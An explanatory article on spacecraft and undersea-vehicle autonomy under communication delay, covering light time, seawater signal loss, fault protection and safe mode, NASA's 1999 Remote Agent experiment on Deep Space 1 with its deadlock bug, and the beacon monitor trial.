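# Onboard autonomy under communication delay in spacecraft and undersea vehicles

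## Why live control fails in deep space and under water

Onboard autonomy is a vehicle's ability to choose and carry out actions without waiting for its operators. Most remotely operated machines need little of it. The pilot of a small drone sees the camera's picture a fraction of a second late, moves a stick and watches the result. Spacecraft engineers call their version of this "ground in the loop", meaning that people on Earth see the latest data before the next action starts. Beyond the Moon, this becomes slow, and for some manoeuvres impossible, because radio signals take minutes or hours to cross the distance. In the sea, radio control becomes difficult within metres of the surface because salt water absorbs radio waves. Space agencies and oceanographers have therefore let the vehicles make some decisions themselves, and have had to decide how much authority to give them and what operators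 learn afterwards about how it was used.

### Light time and the Martian day

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The one-way light time is the time a signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft. An operator who sends a command has to wait at least twice that long to see its effect.

| Spacecraft at | One-way light time | Shortest wait for a reply |
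|---|---|---|
| the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22.4 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Saturn | well over an hour | more than two hours |
| Neptune | 4 hours 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| one light-day (Voyager 1, late 2026) | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The times for the Moon and Neptune come from NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, which also gives November 18, 2026 as the date the Voyager 1 probe would reach one light-day from Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* gives the Saturn figure for Cassini, a Saturn orbiter that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) operated. The range of times for Mars is wide because its distance from Earth varies between about 55 and 400 million kilometres.

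Operators usually send a Mars rover one set of commands per sol, the Martian day of about 24 hours 40 minutes. Distance alone does not explain this schedule, because sixteen 45-minute exchanges would fit into twelve hours even when the planets are farthest apart.

A Mars rover cannot stay in continuous contact with Earth, partly because the planet's rotation puts Mars between the two for about 12 hours of each day, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. The rover's radio is also too small to send many pictures straight home. *Mars Relay Operations Service (MaROS)* (Sauer, 2025) reports that modern landers return over 99% of their data through spacecraft in orbit around Mars. An orbiter can take a rover's data only while it is overhead. The two that carry most of the traffic each pass over two to four times a day, and operators do not use every pass. Some orbiters must also collect the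 data before turning their antennas towards Earth. Relays can be lost without warning. MAVEN, an orbiter that had carried about 900 megabits a day, fell silent in December 2025, and the others had to take over its share.

*AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting routine for the Perseverance rover. The team sends commands early in the sol, when Earth is in the Martian sky. If the commands include a drive, the rover must observe all the rocks the team has chosen before it sets off, because nobody on Earth has yet seen the place where the drive will end. After the drive, the rover sends back pictures of its new location, and the team uses them to choose targets for the next set of commands. JPL notes in its description of the same system that hours of good light and available power can pass before the first picture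 reaches the scientists. Planning once per sol is also closer to the best case than the average. During one 83-sol stretch of driving, the team prepared 48 plans, or one for every 1.7 sols.

### Radio and sound in seawater

Salt water conducts electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives currents in the water, and these turn the energy of the wave into heat. Physicists measure the loss by the skin depth δ, the distance over which the strength of the field falls by a factor of e, about 2.72:

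δ = √(2 / (μ₀σω)) = 1 / √(π f μ₀ σ)

Here f is the frequency of the wave, ω is 2πf, σ is the conductivity of the water and μ₀ is the constant 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre. Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, give 4 siemens per metre as a typical conductivity for seawater. At 10 kHz, the product under the root is then about 0.158, its root is about 0.40, and the skin depth δ is about 2.5 metres. Skin depth is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency, so at 1 MHz, a frequency a hundred times higher, it is ten times smaller, about 0.25 metres.

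The field weakens by a factor of e over each skin depth, so a 10 kHz wave is about 22,000 times weaker after 25 metres, which is ten skin depths. Durham University's *Answer to Electromagnetism Example Question 11* (2021), a worked exercise for physics students, calculates that the field of a 3 MHz wave in slightly saltier water is 4.8 million times weaker after two metres. Satellite and mobile links use far higher frequencies, which penetrate a few centimetres according to *Towards a Connected Heterogeneous All-Medium Integrated Network (CHAIN) for Converged Connectivity* (2026).

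Going down in frequency helps, at a price. At 30 Hz the skin depth is about 46 metres, but the antennas are enormous and the link carries only some bits per minute. (Omeke and colleagues write that such waves can propagate through seawater for thousands of kilometres. That cannot be right for the water itself, given their own value for its conductivity; the long journey takes place in the air above the sea, and only the last stretch runs downwards through the water.)

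Sound travels well in water, so autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are uncrewed and have no control cable, usually carry an acoustic modem to send data as sound. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in the sea, so a signal takes 3.3 seconds to cover 5 kilometres. A message and its reply take 6.7 seconds over that distance, longer than a radio exchange with the Moon.

That delay would be tolerable for many purposes, but the data rate is a harder limit. *Multi-Band Acoustic Modem* (2014) describes a Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution modem that sends between 80 and about 5,000 bits per second, depending on range and conditions. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so it takes about 27 minutes to send at the fastest rate and nearly 28 hours at the slowest. A Mars rover can send the same picture to an orbiter in four seconds at 2 megabits per second, the rate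 NASA gives for the fastest relay link.

The rate is so low because the sea absorbs high-pitched sound quickly, which leaves only a narrow band of usable frequencies that shrinks with distance. In shallow water, sound also bounces off the surface and the bottom, and the echoes can arrive more than a tenth of a second after the direct signal and blur it. Beyond some tens of kilometres there is usually no usable link. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) gives 100 metres to 20 kilometres as the typical range.

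Light can carry data faster, but only over short distances. Omeke and colleagues report optical links above a gigabit per second over 100 metres in the best conditions, but in typical ocean water the signal may reach only 10 to 20 metres. A cable fully restores live control, and many submersibles have one, but it ties the vehicle to a ship, and a research ship costs between $20,000 and $50,000 a day. Without a cable, a vehicle has to surface and raise an antenna to get a fast link.

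### From timed commands to goals

When operators cannot steer a vehicle live, they must give it instructions in advance, in more or less detail. ECSS (2025), the European body that writes standards for space projects, distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, people on the ground control the spacecraft in real time, and it stores a few commands only for safety. At the second, it carries out a stored plan. At the third, it can also react to events. At the fourth, it receives goals and can revise its own plan to reach them.

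The classic method is a stored plan called a command sequence, a list of commands, usually timed, that operators prepare and the spacecraft carries out as written. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of an introduction to space flight, explains that many commands start when the onboard clock reaches a given count. It shows an excerpt from Cassini's 2000 flyby of Jupiter in which the cameras and an ultraviolet instrument start within the same second. This method works well in empty space, where positions are known months ahead, but less well on the surface of another planet. If a rover is scheduled to photograph a ledge at 14:00 and the drive there takes longer than planned, the camera still fires at 14:00 and photographs whatever is in front of it.

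A conditional command would fix that by having the software take the picture once the drive has ended, provided that the battery charge is above a set level. The operators still specify every action, but the software selects among them based on what it measures. With goal-based commanding, the operators would ask only for a picture of the ledge before dusk. An onboard planner, software that chooses and schedules activities, would then work out when to warm up the camera, whether to recharge first and what to drop if time runs short. NASA first gave a planner of this kind control of a spacecraft in 1999, on the probe Deep Space 1.

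Each step gives operators less control over detail, but they still set operating limits, the bounds on resources, place, time and action within which the vehicle may decide for itself. ECSS also requires that the ground can switch each autonomous function on and off individually, and that the spacecraft reports every onboard action that changes its configuration or calls for intervention. But at Saturn, operators would learn of a bad decision more than an hour later, and their command to disable the function would take more than another hour to arrive. Any safeguard that must stop a bad action sooner therefore has to be on board already.

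### Fault protection, safe mode and the command-loss timer

Delay matters even more when equipment breaks down. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after raising the pressure in the tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first abnormal reading reached Earth. Spacecraft therefore carry fault protection, onboard software that detects faults and responds without waiting for operators.

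Onboard fault protection consists largely of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage, with a preset threshold. Many monitors also count consecutive readings beyond the threshold and request a response only when the count passes a set number, so that one bad reading does not shut down a healthy spacecraft. Under the JPL practice that Morgan describes, onboard software should deal with a fault only if ground controllers could not practically do so, or could not do so in time. In either case, ground controllers diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

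The general-purpose response is safe mode, a minimal state in which a spacecraft maintains power, temperature and contact while it waits for instructions. On a typical JPL spacecraft, the software stops the running command sequence, switches off everything inessential, turns the spacecraft to an attitude that keeps its temperatures safe, and changes to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but doesn't need precise pointing. ECSS recommends that a deep-space craft be able to survive in safe mode for ten days longer than the longest solar conjunction, when the Sun is close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth and disrupts radio. The software enters safe mode by itself, but only controllers on the ground may start the recovery.

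On July 4, 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe reached Pluto, its computer overloaded while compressing pictures and receiving the commands for the flyby at the same time, as Science News' *New Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby* (2015) reported. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth. Controllers had no signal for 81 minutes, based on the times in NASA's *New Horizons Team Responds to Spacecraft Anomaly*. A message to the probe and its reply took nine hours in total, so nobody on Earth could have helped restore the link. Controllers then had to return the probe to its flight plan, which NASA expected to take from one to several days.

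A spacecraft has only one chance to complete the engine burn that puts it into orbit around a planet, so stopping partway can be the worst response to a fault. Morgan writes that during such critical events, JPL's fault responses must let the event finish on time, and the safety of the spacecraft comes second until it has. ECSS places more emphasis on safe mode, saying that no planned operation, even a critical one, should require operators to inhibit it. A designer could perhaps satisfy both with responses that repair a fault quickly enough for the operation to continue.

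Safe mode does not help if the spacecraft is otherwise working but cannot receive commands. A command-loss timer covers this case. Every command from Earth resets the timer, typically to several days or a week. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a failure of the spacecraft's own receiving equipment. In Morgan's account, Cassini responded by first entering safe mode and pointing its main antenna at the Sun, because Earth is always close to the Sun as seen from Saturn. It then waited 15 hours to let controllers try to get through. If no command arrived, it began swapping radio parts for their spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes, and finally swapped the main computer. Then it repeated the sequence. JPL designs other fault responses to stop after a while, to prevent endless false alarms, but this one continues until the spacecraft receives a command.

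The small lunar orbiter CAPSTONE stopped receiving commands on January 26, 2023, though it stayed on course and kept sending telemetry (measurements and status reports). Eleven days later, on February 6, its command-loss timer ran out and rebooted the spacecraft, and two-way contact returned, according to NASA's *CAPSTONE to Test Technologies After Recovery from Communications Issue* (2023). Advanced Space, the company that owns CAPSTONE, said that the protection had worked as designed but that it would change its procedures to make the next recovery faster. A shorter timer would have restored contact sooner, but it would also run out more often when the receiver is fine and the controllers have nothing to send.

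Fault protection is software and can fail like any other software. The previous July, during CAPSTONE's first weeks in flight, its operators sent a badly formatted command that disabled the radio. NASA reported that the fault detection should have rebooted the radio immediately but didn't because of an error in the flight software. The onboard system cleared the fault later. MAVEN never recovered, and NASA gave up the orbiter in June 2026, six months after its last signal.

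### Delayed, narrow and absent contact

People often use "out of contact" to describe three different conditions these vehicles face. In delayed contact, messages arrive complete but late. In narrow contact, messages may arrive promptly, but the link can carry only a small part of the data the vehicle has collected. With no contact, nothing arrives for minutes or even months. Distance alone does not determine which condition applies. CAPSTONE lost its incoming link altogether when it was little more than a light-second away, while New Horizons, in normal flight, sent home detailed pictures from four and a half light-hours away.

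Delay is the main obstacle to live control of Deep Space 1 and of the Mars rovers that choose their own targets, schedule their own day and steer around rocks, although the rovers also go without any contact between relay passes. Delay is a harsher problem during landings on Mars and touchdowns on asteroids, because the vehicle has to correct an error before a reply from Earth could arrive. The Moon is a borderline case, since a rover can stand still during the 2.6-second delay, but that is a long time for a lander just above the ground.

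An AUV within range of an acoustic modem usually has only narrow contact with its operators. They may be able to follow its position and send it a short order, but they cannot see its camera images, so the vehicle must choose what to sample. Contact can also be narrow in space, because of cost as much as physics. Large antennas on Earth are expensive and many missions share them, so engineers have tried having a distant spacecraft send a simple tone that indicates whether it needs attention.

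Drifting floats and gliders, which are AUVs that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for months, are out of contact for most of their time at sea. They surface at intervals to report by satellite and receive new commands. Many AUVs also carry a drop weight, ballast that the vehicle releases to float up if other systems fail. This doesn't help under an ice shelf, because the vehicle comes to rest against the underside of the ice with its data still on board.

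## Remote Agent takes command of Deep Space 1, 1999

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies in flight. They included an ion engine, which produces very little thrust but can run for weeks, and a navigation system that worked out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids. The probe also tested a way to report its health by radio tone. In May 1999 the operators handed control to Remote Agent, a goal-based program that NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had developed.

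The case for such a program was largely about people and money. In *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) put the ground crew of a large planetary mission at 100 to 300, and attributed the size of Cassini's team to the work of preparing for possible faults. Engineers cannot write a response to every combination of faults in advance, so they simplify, for example by assuming that only one thing breaks at a time. Muscettola and colleagues wanted the software to derive its response on board from a description of the spacecraft. The standard objection was that the search could take too long, since even simple-looking planning problems can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They replied that experiments in the early 1990s had found most problems of a related kind easy and the hard ones rare, so a well-constrained search should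 usually finish in time, a claim the team spent much of 1999 testing.

### From a goal to a command

Remote Agent had four main parts, which Bernard, Dorais and colleagues describe in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000), the team's final report. One part, the mission manager, stored the goals. The flight had only two: spend an hour a day on navigation, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The mission manager picked the goals for the next stretch of the mission and passed them to the planner, along with a forecast of the spacecraft's state when the new plan began.

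The planner (in full, the planner/scheduler) worked with timelines, one for each thing that could change, such as the engine, the camera or the direction in which the spacecraft pointed. It filled them with activities, each with its own conditions. Thrusting, for example, required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after, the spacecraft to hold one direction throughout, and 2,416 watts of power. When the planner added a period of thrust, it therefore also had to add a period of pointing in the right direction, and it might have to add a turn first. When its choices contradicted each other, it went back to the most recent one and tried another option. Each plan for the flight contained 15 to 25 activities to carry out and around a hundred constraints, and took the probe's 20 MHz processor 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

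The operators had to specify little, as the navigation goal shows. According to the planner's model, navigation needed pictures of asteroids, so the planner requested a list of targets from the navigation software and scheduled a picture-taking task for each one. Each task required the camera to be on and aimed at the asteroid, so the planner got the length of the turn from the attitude-control software and scheduled the turn before the picture.

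The executive then carried out the plan. A task such as "take navigation pictures" was too abstract for the hardware, so the executive broke it down as it went, sending individual commands to the ordinary flight software and checking that each had worked. It also maintained the conditions a task relied on. If the camera switched off during the pictures, the executive would interrupt the task and try to turn the camera back on. Tasks had ranges of permitted times, so a spacecraft turn that ran a little long didn't invalidate the rest of the plan.

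The diagnosis module, Livingstone, tracked every command the executive sent and compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware. Each component in the model was always in one of several modes. A power switch could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, among others, and a sensor could be working or broken. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that agreed with all the readings. Suppose the executive has commanded a switch off and the current sensor still shows 0.3 amps. Either the switch has stayed on or the sensor is wrong, and a reading from elsewhere in the circuit may show which. Most components also had an "unknown" mode, compatible with any reading, so that Livingstone could register unforeseen failures. To suggest a repair, it searched the same model for the least demanding action that would restore the condition the executive needed.

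### The camera switch

In the main test, engineers simulated a camera that would not turn off. They fed Remote Agent false readings that it could not distinguish from real ones.

At the end of a round of pictures, the plan called for the executive to switch off the camera. The executive issued the command, and Livingstone's model predicted that the switch would read "off", but it still read "on". Livingstone concluded that the switch had failed to move and recommended sending the command again. The plan remained in force during these attempts because the task included spare time for repairs. After several attempts, Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck and had nothing more to recommend. The executive then discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into standby and sent the planner a description of the spacecraft's current state, including that the camera was stuck on.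 The planner drew up a second plan for the remaining goals that allowed for the camera's power use, and the executive left standby and started on it.

On most missions, a fault like this would have put the spacecraft into safe mode. Remote Agent's standby was only a pause for replanning, and the ordinary fault protection did not register it as a fault.

In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project asked the team not to switch the camera off at all, because of worries about its temperature. The team kept the fake failure, a false "stuck" reading, active throughout the two-day test, so the real switch never received a command.

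### What the agent could not do

Remote Agent was originally meant to be part of the probe's main flight software. In March 1997 the project adopted software from the earlier Mars Pathfinder mission instead, and reduced Remote Agent to a limited experiment of six days at most.

All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through a manager task, a small program that had been on board since launch as part of the ordinary flight software. The manager could start Remote Agent, stop it cleanly or kill it, and it discarded messages meant for Remote Agent when the experiment was not running. A single command from the ground or from the onboard fault protection could disable the agent completely. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this tight control was an important factor in persuading the project that controllers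 could easily take the spacecraft back.

Remote Agent also had to stay within 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory and 45% of its processor time, and to run at a lower priority than the program for ordinary command sequences. It could command the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the spacecraft's attitude and a few power switches. It could turn the spacecraft only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds for reacting to a fault slightly lower than those of the ordinary fault protection, so that Remote Agent would respond first. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault itself.

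With these limits in place, Bernard and colleagues saw only two ways Remote Agent could still harm the spacecraft. It could use too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or it could send a bad command. They tested the first by having it run a script that deliberately overused resources. For the second, they had specialists review everything it did in the expected scenarios, and ran automatic checks against the spacecraft's operating rules.

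The operators could follow the experiment through telemetry that averaged 10 bits per second. It included messages for each step of the plan, each change in Livingstone's diagnosis and the planner's progress, and a log of about a megabyte was to be sent down at the end. The messages compactly recorded what the software did and why, but many made sense only together with earlier ones. A ground display of the plan's progress could not handle lost packets, and it sometimes showed the wrong state during the flight.

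### Testing a program that writes its own plans

Engineers can rehearse a conventional command sequence in full before it flies, but Remote Agent could produce far more sequences than anyone could rehearse. The best simulators were also scarce and ran no faster than real time. The team managed 10 tests in four weeks on one of them, the "hotbench".

The team structured its testing as a pyramid. At the bottom, it ran hundreds of variations overnight on computers with simple simulators, skipping idle hours in some runs. In the middle, it tested the most likely and most damaging faults on a flight-type processor with the project's own simulators. At the top, it ran only the expected scenarios and a few spacecraft safety checks on machines connected to spare flight hardware. This approach relied on the assumption that Remote Agent would exchange the same kinds of messages with the flight software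 on every platform, so results from the bottom would hold at the top.

Nayak and colleagues report finding and fixing over 800 bugs in six months through the tests at the bottom of the pyramid. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports over two years. The second figure is lower partly because developers often fixed a bug without filing a report.

From January 1999 the team stopped fixing every bug it found. A board of senior members examined each proposed change line by line and rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten. Every fix altered a program that had already been through several rounds of tests, and there was no longer time to repeat them all, so it was often safer to fly with a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

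The planner caused the most trouble in these last months. It was working correctly but running out of time, "thrashing" among choices that led nowhere. One cause was that the testers had assumed turns of at most 20 minutes, when real ones could take over an hour. Another was that the team had squeezed the experiment from six days into two, which removed the gaps between activities that had made planning easy. The project now wanted no more than 12 hours of engine thrust, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid. The automatic tests had missed the problem because they covered every pair of settings, but one of the worst cases depended on three: how long the engine took to start, how long the first turn took and when the next round of pictures was due.

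These were the hard cases that Muscettola and colleagues had hoped would be rare. The most important question was whether the planner could cope if a fault forced it to replan at an awkward moment. A fault could come in any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. Instead of testing them all, the team worked out by hand the 25 moments when the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of the possible start times, or about 14 minutes over two days. They left the planner as it was and wrote a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

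### Seventeen to twenty-one May

An unrelated fault on May 6 sent Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. That left one week for Remote Agent, so the project team agreed to skip an easier 12-hour trial and go straight to the two-day test. In the skipped trial, the agent would have carried out a plan made on the ground.

Confirmation that Remote Agent was in control reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. California time on Monday, May 17. That evening, mission engineer Rayman (1999) noted in his public diary, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, that the probe was 120 million kilometres away and a signal took over 13 minutes to make the round trip.

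The first surprise came within hours, when a graph of the planner's search showed the ground team that it was backtracking much more than in the previous day's rehearsal. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to the file of target asteroids, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on the ground simulator, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one they had practised. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort was "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy."

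The camera test followed and went as intended. Remote Agent then turned the probe toward the asteroids and photographed them. The probe could not communicate with Earth during this time. Remote Agent then started the ion engine.

At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team saw that Remote Agent had not issued the command to end the engine's thrust. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, though other parts of Remote Agent were still running and the spacecraft was healthy. Since nothing was in danger, the operators first sent commands that would reveal more about the agent's state without disturbing it. According to Rayman, some of these provided clues to the cause. The operators halted the experiment from the ground at 4:10 in the afternoon, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), a reprint of JPL's statement. The engine shut down through a back-up command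 that Remote Agent had issued when it started the thrust. The team estimated that the experiment had met 70% of its objectives.

By the end of the afternoon the programmers had found the bug that stopped the experiment and written a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30%. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but, following the same reasoning as the change board earlier, rejected the patch as insufficiently tested. The bug had never appeared on the ground, so it was unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

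Remote Agent ran again on Friday with the bug still in it, and handled three more simulated faults. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, traced a problem to a faulty sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to another method of attitude control when a thruster stuck shut. But during preparations to start the ion engine, a message confirming one of the steps was lost before it reached Remote Agent. The agent's record of the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state, so it sent the engine no further commands and went on with the rest of the plan. The planned thrust never took place. The team knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Repeating the readings at intervals would have solved this, but the team had considered that beyond the scope of an experiment. Bernard and colleagues had not found the cause of the loss when they wrote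 their report the following year.

### Two threads waiting for each other

The bug that stopped the executive was a race condition, an error that appears only when parts of a program run in a certain order. The executive consisted of many threads, which are parts of a program that take turns on the processor. Two of them had to wait for signals from each other.

In a simplified version, thread A sleeps until thread B signals that there is work to do, and then signals back. B might signal while A is still busy, so the program counts B's signals. Before going to sleep, A compares the count with the number it has already dealt with. If there is a new signal, A skips the sleep and does the work, so it almost never misses a signal.

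| Step | Thread A | Thread B | B's signals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has dealt with 5, sees a count of 5, decides to sleep | | 5 |
| 2 | | Sends a signal, but A is not asleep yet, so nothing wakes | 6 |
| 3 | | Goes to sleep until A signals | 6 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep until B signals | | 6 |

Each thread is now waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock, and neither will ever wake. The error occurs only if B's signal arrives in the brief gap between A's check and A's sleep. If the signal had come slightly earlier, A would have read a count of 6 and stayed awake, and if it had come slightly later, it would have woken A. Putting the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, prevents the error.

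JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, saying the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. More such runs might not have helped much, because testers could not control the order in which the threads ran, which depended on whatever else the computer was doing.

### The same error, two years earlier

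Another group at Ames had already found this kind of error in Remote Agent. In April and May 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A model checker works through every order in which a program's threads can act and reports any that breaks a stated rule.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with program size, so the group first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with only a few tasks. The reduction took 12 person-weeks, and each check then took at most 20 seconds. They stated two rules: a task must give up everything it has reserved before it ends, and if a condition that tasks depend on fails, those tasks must end too. The checks led them to five errors, four of which were caused by threads interleaving in unexpected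 ways. In one, a monitoring thread checked for changes, found none and went to sleep, missing a change that occurred between the check and the sleep. The group recommended a critical section to fix this.

Programmers later repeated the pattern in new code for another part of the executive, and that code failed in flight. Nobody had run the model checker on it. Havelund and colleagues explain that their goal in 1997 was to evaluate the method. Checking the whole executive was not their task, and they lacked the resources to do it.

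After the failure, they tried to find the bug without help from the Remote Agent team. They received the source code on the Friday of the second run and knew only that the bug involved communication between two processes. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who were not told where the suspected bug was, built a small model of those lines in Java, and a tool the group had been developing since 1997 translated it for SPIN. By Sunday morning, SPIN had found the deadlock.

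The weekend's work is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because people chose the 700 lines by eye and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker mainly confirmed a suspicion. The 1997 result is stronger evidence, because nobody then had a failure to work back from, and the developers agreed that testing would probably have missed those errors. It didn't prevent the 1999 failure, though, because nobody looked for the same kind of error in the code that came afterwards.

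### How complete was the success?

NASA announced that Remote Agent had met 100% of its objectives, which was true of the objectives as the team had written them. They were a list of abilities to demonstrate: making a plan on board, replanning after a failure, detecting a fault and recovering from it, and accepting new goals from the ground. The objectives required only one demonstration of each ability and set no standard for reliability.

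JPL gives the length of the two runs as 29 hours and six hours. The executive was deadlocked for at least the last nine of the 29, so Remote Agent actively commanded the spacecraft for roughly 26 hours at most. Those hours fell during quiet cruise, and Remote Agent had a model of only part of the spacecraft and faced faults its developers had chosen and rehearsed. It never ended a period of thrust as planned. The first time, it stalled with the engine running, and the second time, the engine never started. Rayman argued that the Friday thrust was unnecessary because Remote Agent had already turned the engine on earlier in the week. Turning the engine on satisfies the list, but an operator might reasonably also want evidence that Remote Agent could turn it off.

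The release also quotes Muscettola as saying that Remote Agent provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. The software's role seems smaller in the final report. Remote Agent's telemetry showed that it was running but had stopped executing the plan, which ruled out some explanations. The team then found the error in the code.

The unplanned events are in some ways better evidence than the planned ones. The planner handled a set of asteroids that nobody had rehearsed, and because new goals were easy to write, the team could fly a new scenario within three days of the failure. The back-up command for the engine also worked when the executive did not. However, Bernard and colleagues concede that they had no method to characterise how Remote Agent would behave in novel situations, so it was hard to say exactly where it would stop behaving correctly. That seems to me the most serious gap,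 because the program's purpose was to handle novel situations.

### After the flight

Remote Agent had cost $8 million by June 1999, including the early prototype and the period when it was still part of the main flight software. It never flew again as a whole, but parts of it did. The team rewrote the planner and Livingstone from Lisp into C++, which was more common in flight software. In 2004 NASA put the new version, Livingstone 2, on the Earth Observing One satellite, where it ran alongside a different onboard planner and monitored the instruments and imaging, as Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*.

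According to SpaceNews, an earlier version of EUROPA, an automated planning system from Ames, flew in Remote Agent. EUROPA later became part of MAPGEN, which operators on Earth used to build daily plans for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The software proposed a schedule, and operators could change it before sending it to Mars. Planners that act without that review have since run on the Perseverance rover and on underwater vehicles.

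## Beacon tones and summary reports from distant spacecraft

Most telemetry from a healthy spacecraft shows only that it is healthy, yet receiving it takes hours on a large antenna, and engineers have to read it. In the late 1990s NASA was starting to charge new missions for time on the Deep Space Network, its worldwide set of antennas for distant probes, and the network could not have served all the missions then planned. Deep Space 1, the probe that carried Remote Agent, therefore also tested a way for operators to work with much less data.

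In beacon monitoring, onboard software assesses the spacecraft's health and sends a radio tone that indicates how urgently the spacecraft needs contact. Operators schedule a full telemetry session only if the tone shows that one is needed. JPL's final report on its trial of this method, *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* (DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, 2000), defines four tones and specifies what the absence of a tone means.

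| Tone | Offset from carrier | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | Everything works; no telemetry needed | |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself to clear an error |
| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft may get worse or lose data | Memory nearly full; non-critical hardware failure |
| Urgent | 35 kHz | Emergency that the spacecraft cannot fix; make contact immediately | Power unit failed; ion engine's pivot stuck |
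| None | | Beacon is off, antenna points away from Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission | |

Operators could change which onboard events triggered which tone. *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, gives the example of a device reset, which might be urgent early in a mission, when nobody expects it, but merely interesting a year later.

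### Detecting a weak tone

The probe's radio sent a tone by suppressing its carrier frequency and putting the power into matching signals on either side. For the nominal tone, the nearest pair lay 20 kHz above and below the carrier. The receiver only had to detect the spacing, so it could use a smaller antenna than telemetry requires.

The detector was meant to recognise a signal no stronger than the noise in one hertz of bandwidth, given 1,000 seconds of observation. A long observation makes a weak tone stand out, but the probe's oscillator drifted, which would have spread the tone across many frequencies. The detector therefore cut the recording into short pieces, calculated the spectrum of each, shifted the spectra to cancel the drift and added them together. It did this for all four spacings and picked the strongest result. If that result fell below a set threshold, the output was "no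 signal". The team received the result by e-mail or pager, and in the design Sherwood and colleagues describe, somebody had to acknowledge every message.

### Summaries and learned alarm limits

If a tone indicated that contact was needed, the probe would send a summary of everything since the last session, with the most important data first. The summary began with an overview, such as the number of alarms. It then gave "episodes", which were detailed readings from around the time of each alarm, taken from the sensor that had crossed its limit and from related ones. Snapshots of all the sensors, taken perhaps every 15 minutes, covered the time between episodes. The software monitored 76 measurements and could apply different limits depending on whether the probe was cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring.

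Fixed alarm limits must allow for the worst case, so a reading can fall within them and still be abnormal for the circumstances. A program called ELMER instead used limits that varied with time and other readings. The team trained it on the ground with data from the first four months of healthy flight and sent the learned limits to the probe. In a ground test, ELMER flagged a heater that had switched on unexpectedly when the solar panels turned away from the Sun, although nobody had described that situation to it. The probe's fault protection continued to use only fixed limits.

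### Results from the flight

The team ran tone tests on 12 days between January and April 1999. In several, the engineers at the detector did not know which tones to expect. On three days in April the onboard beacon software set the tone, and each time the detector found the 25 kHz "interesting" signal. Detection usually worked, but an engineer often had to correct the expected frequency by hand first because it was several kilohertz off. On March 24 nobody entered the correction, and the tones appeared at the wrong frequencies.

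The team aimed to detect 95% of the tones. The tests produced about thirty, too few to establish that rate with 95% confidence, which would take 59 in a row without a miss. The team also wanted the software to choose the right tone in at least 95% of urgent cases. They could not test this in flight because they never enabled the software that would have sent the urgent tone when the probe entered safe mode.

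The summary software raised many false alarms, some for mundane reasons. Within hours of its first start in February, several sensors went into alarm because the team had written many limits in physical units while the probe stored raw numbers. In March, sensors that could only read from 0 to 255 showed negative values because a bug elsewhere in the flight software was subtracting 256 from every reading above 127. With limits of 100 and 200, for example, a healthy reading of 150 became −106 and set off the alarm. The team could shift the limits if both were above 127, but if only one was, no setting worked until a new version of the software arrived in June.

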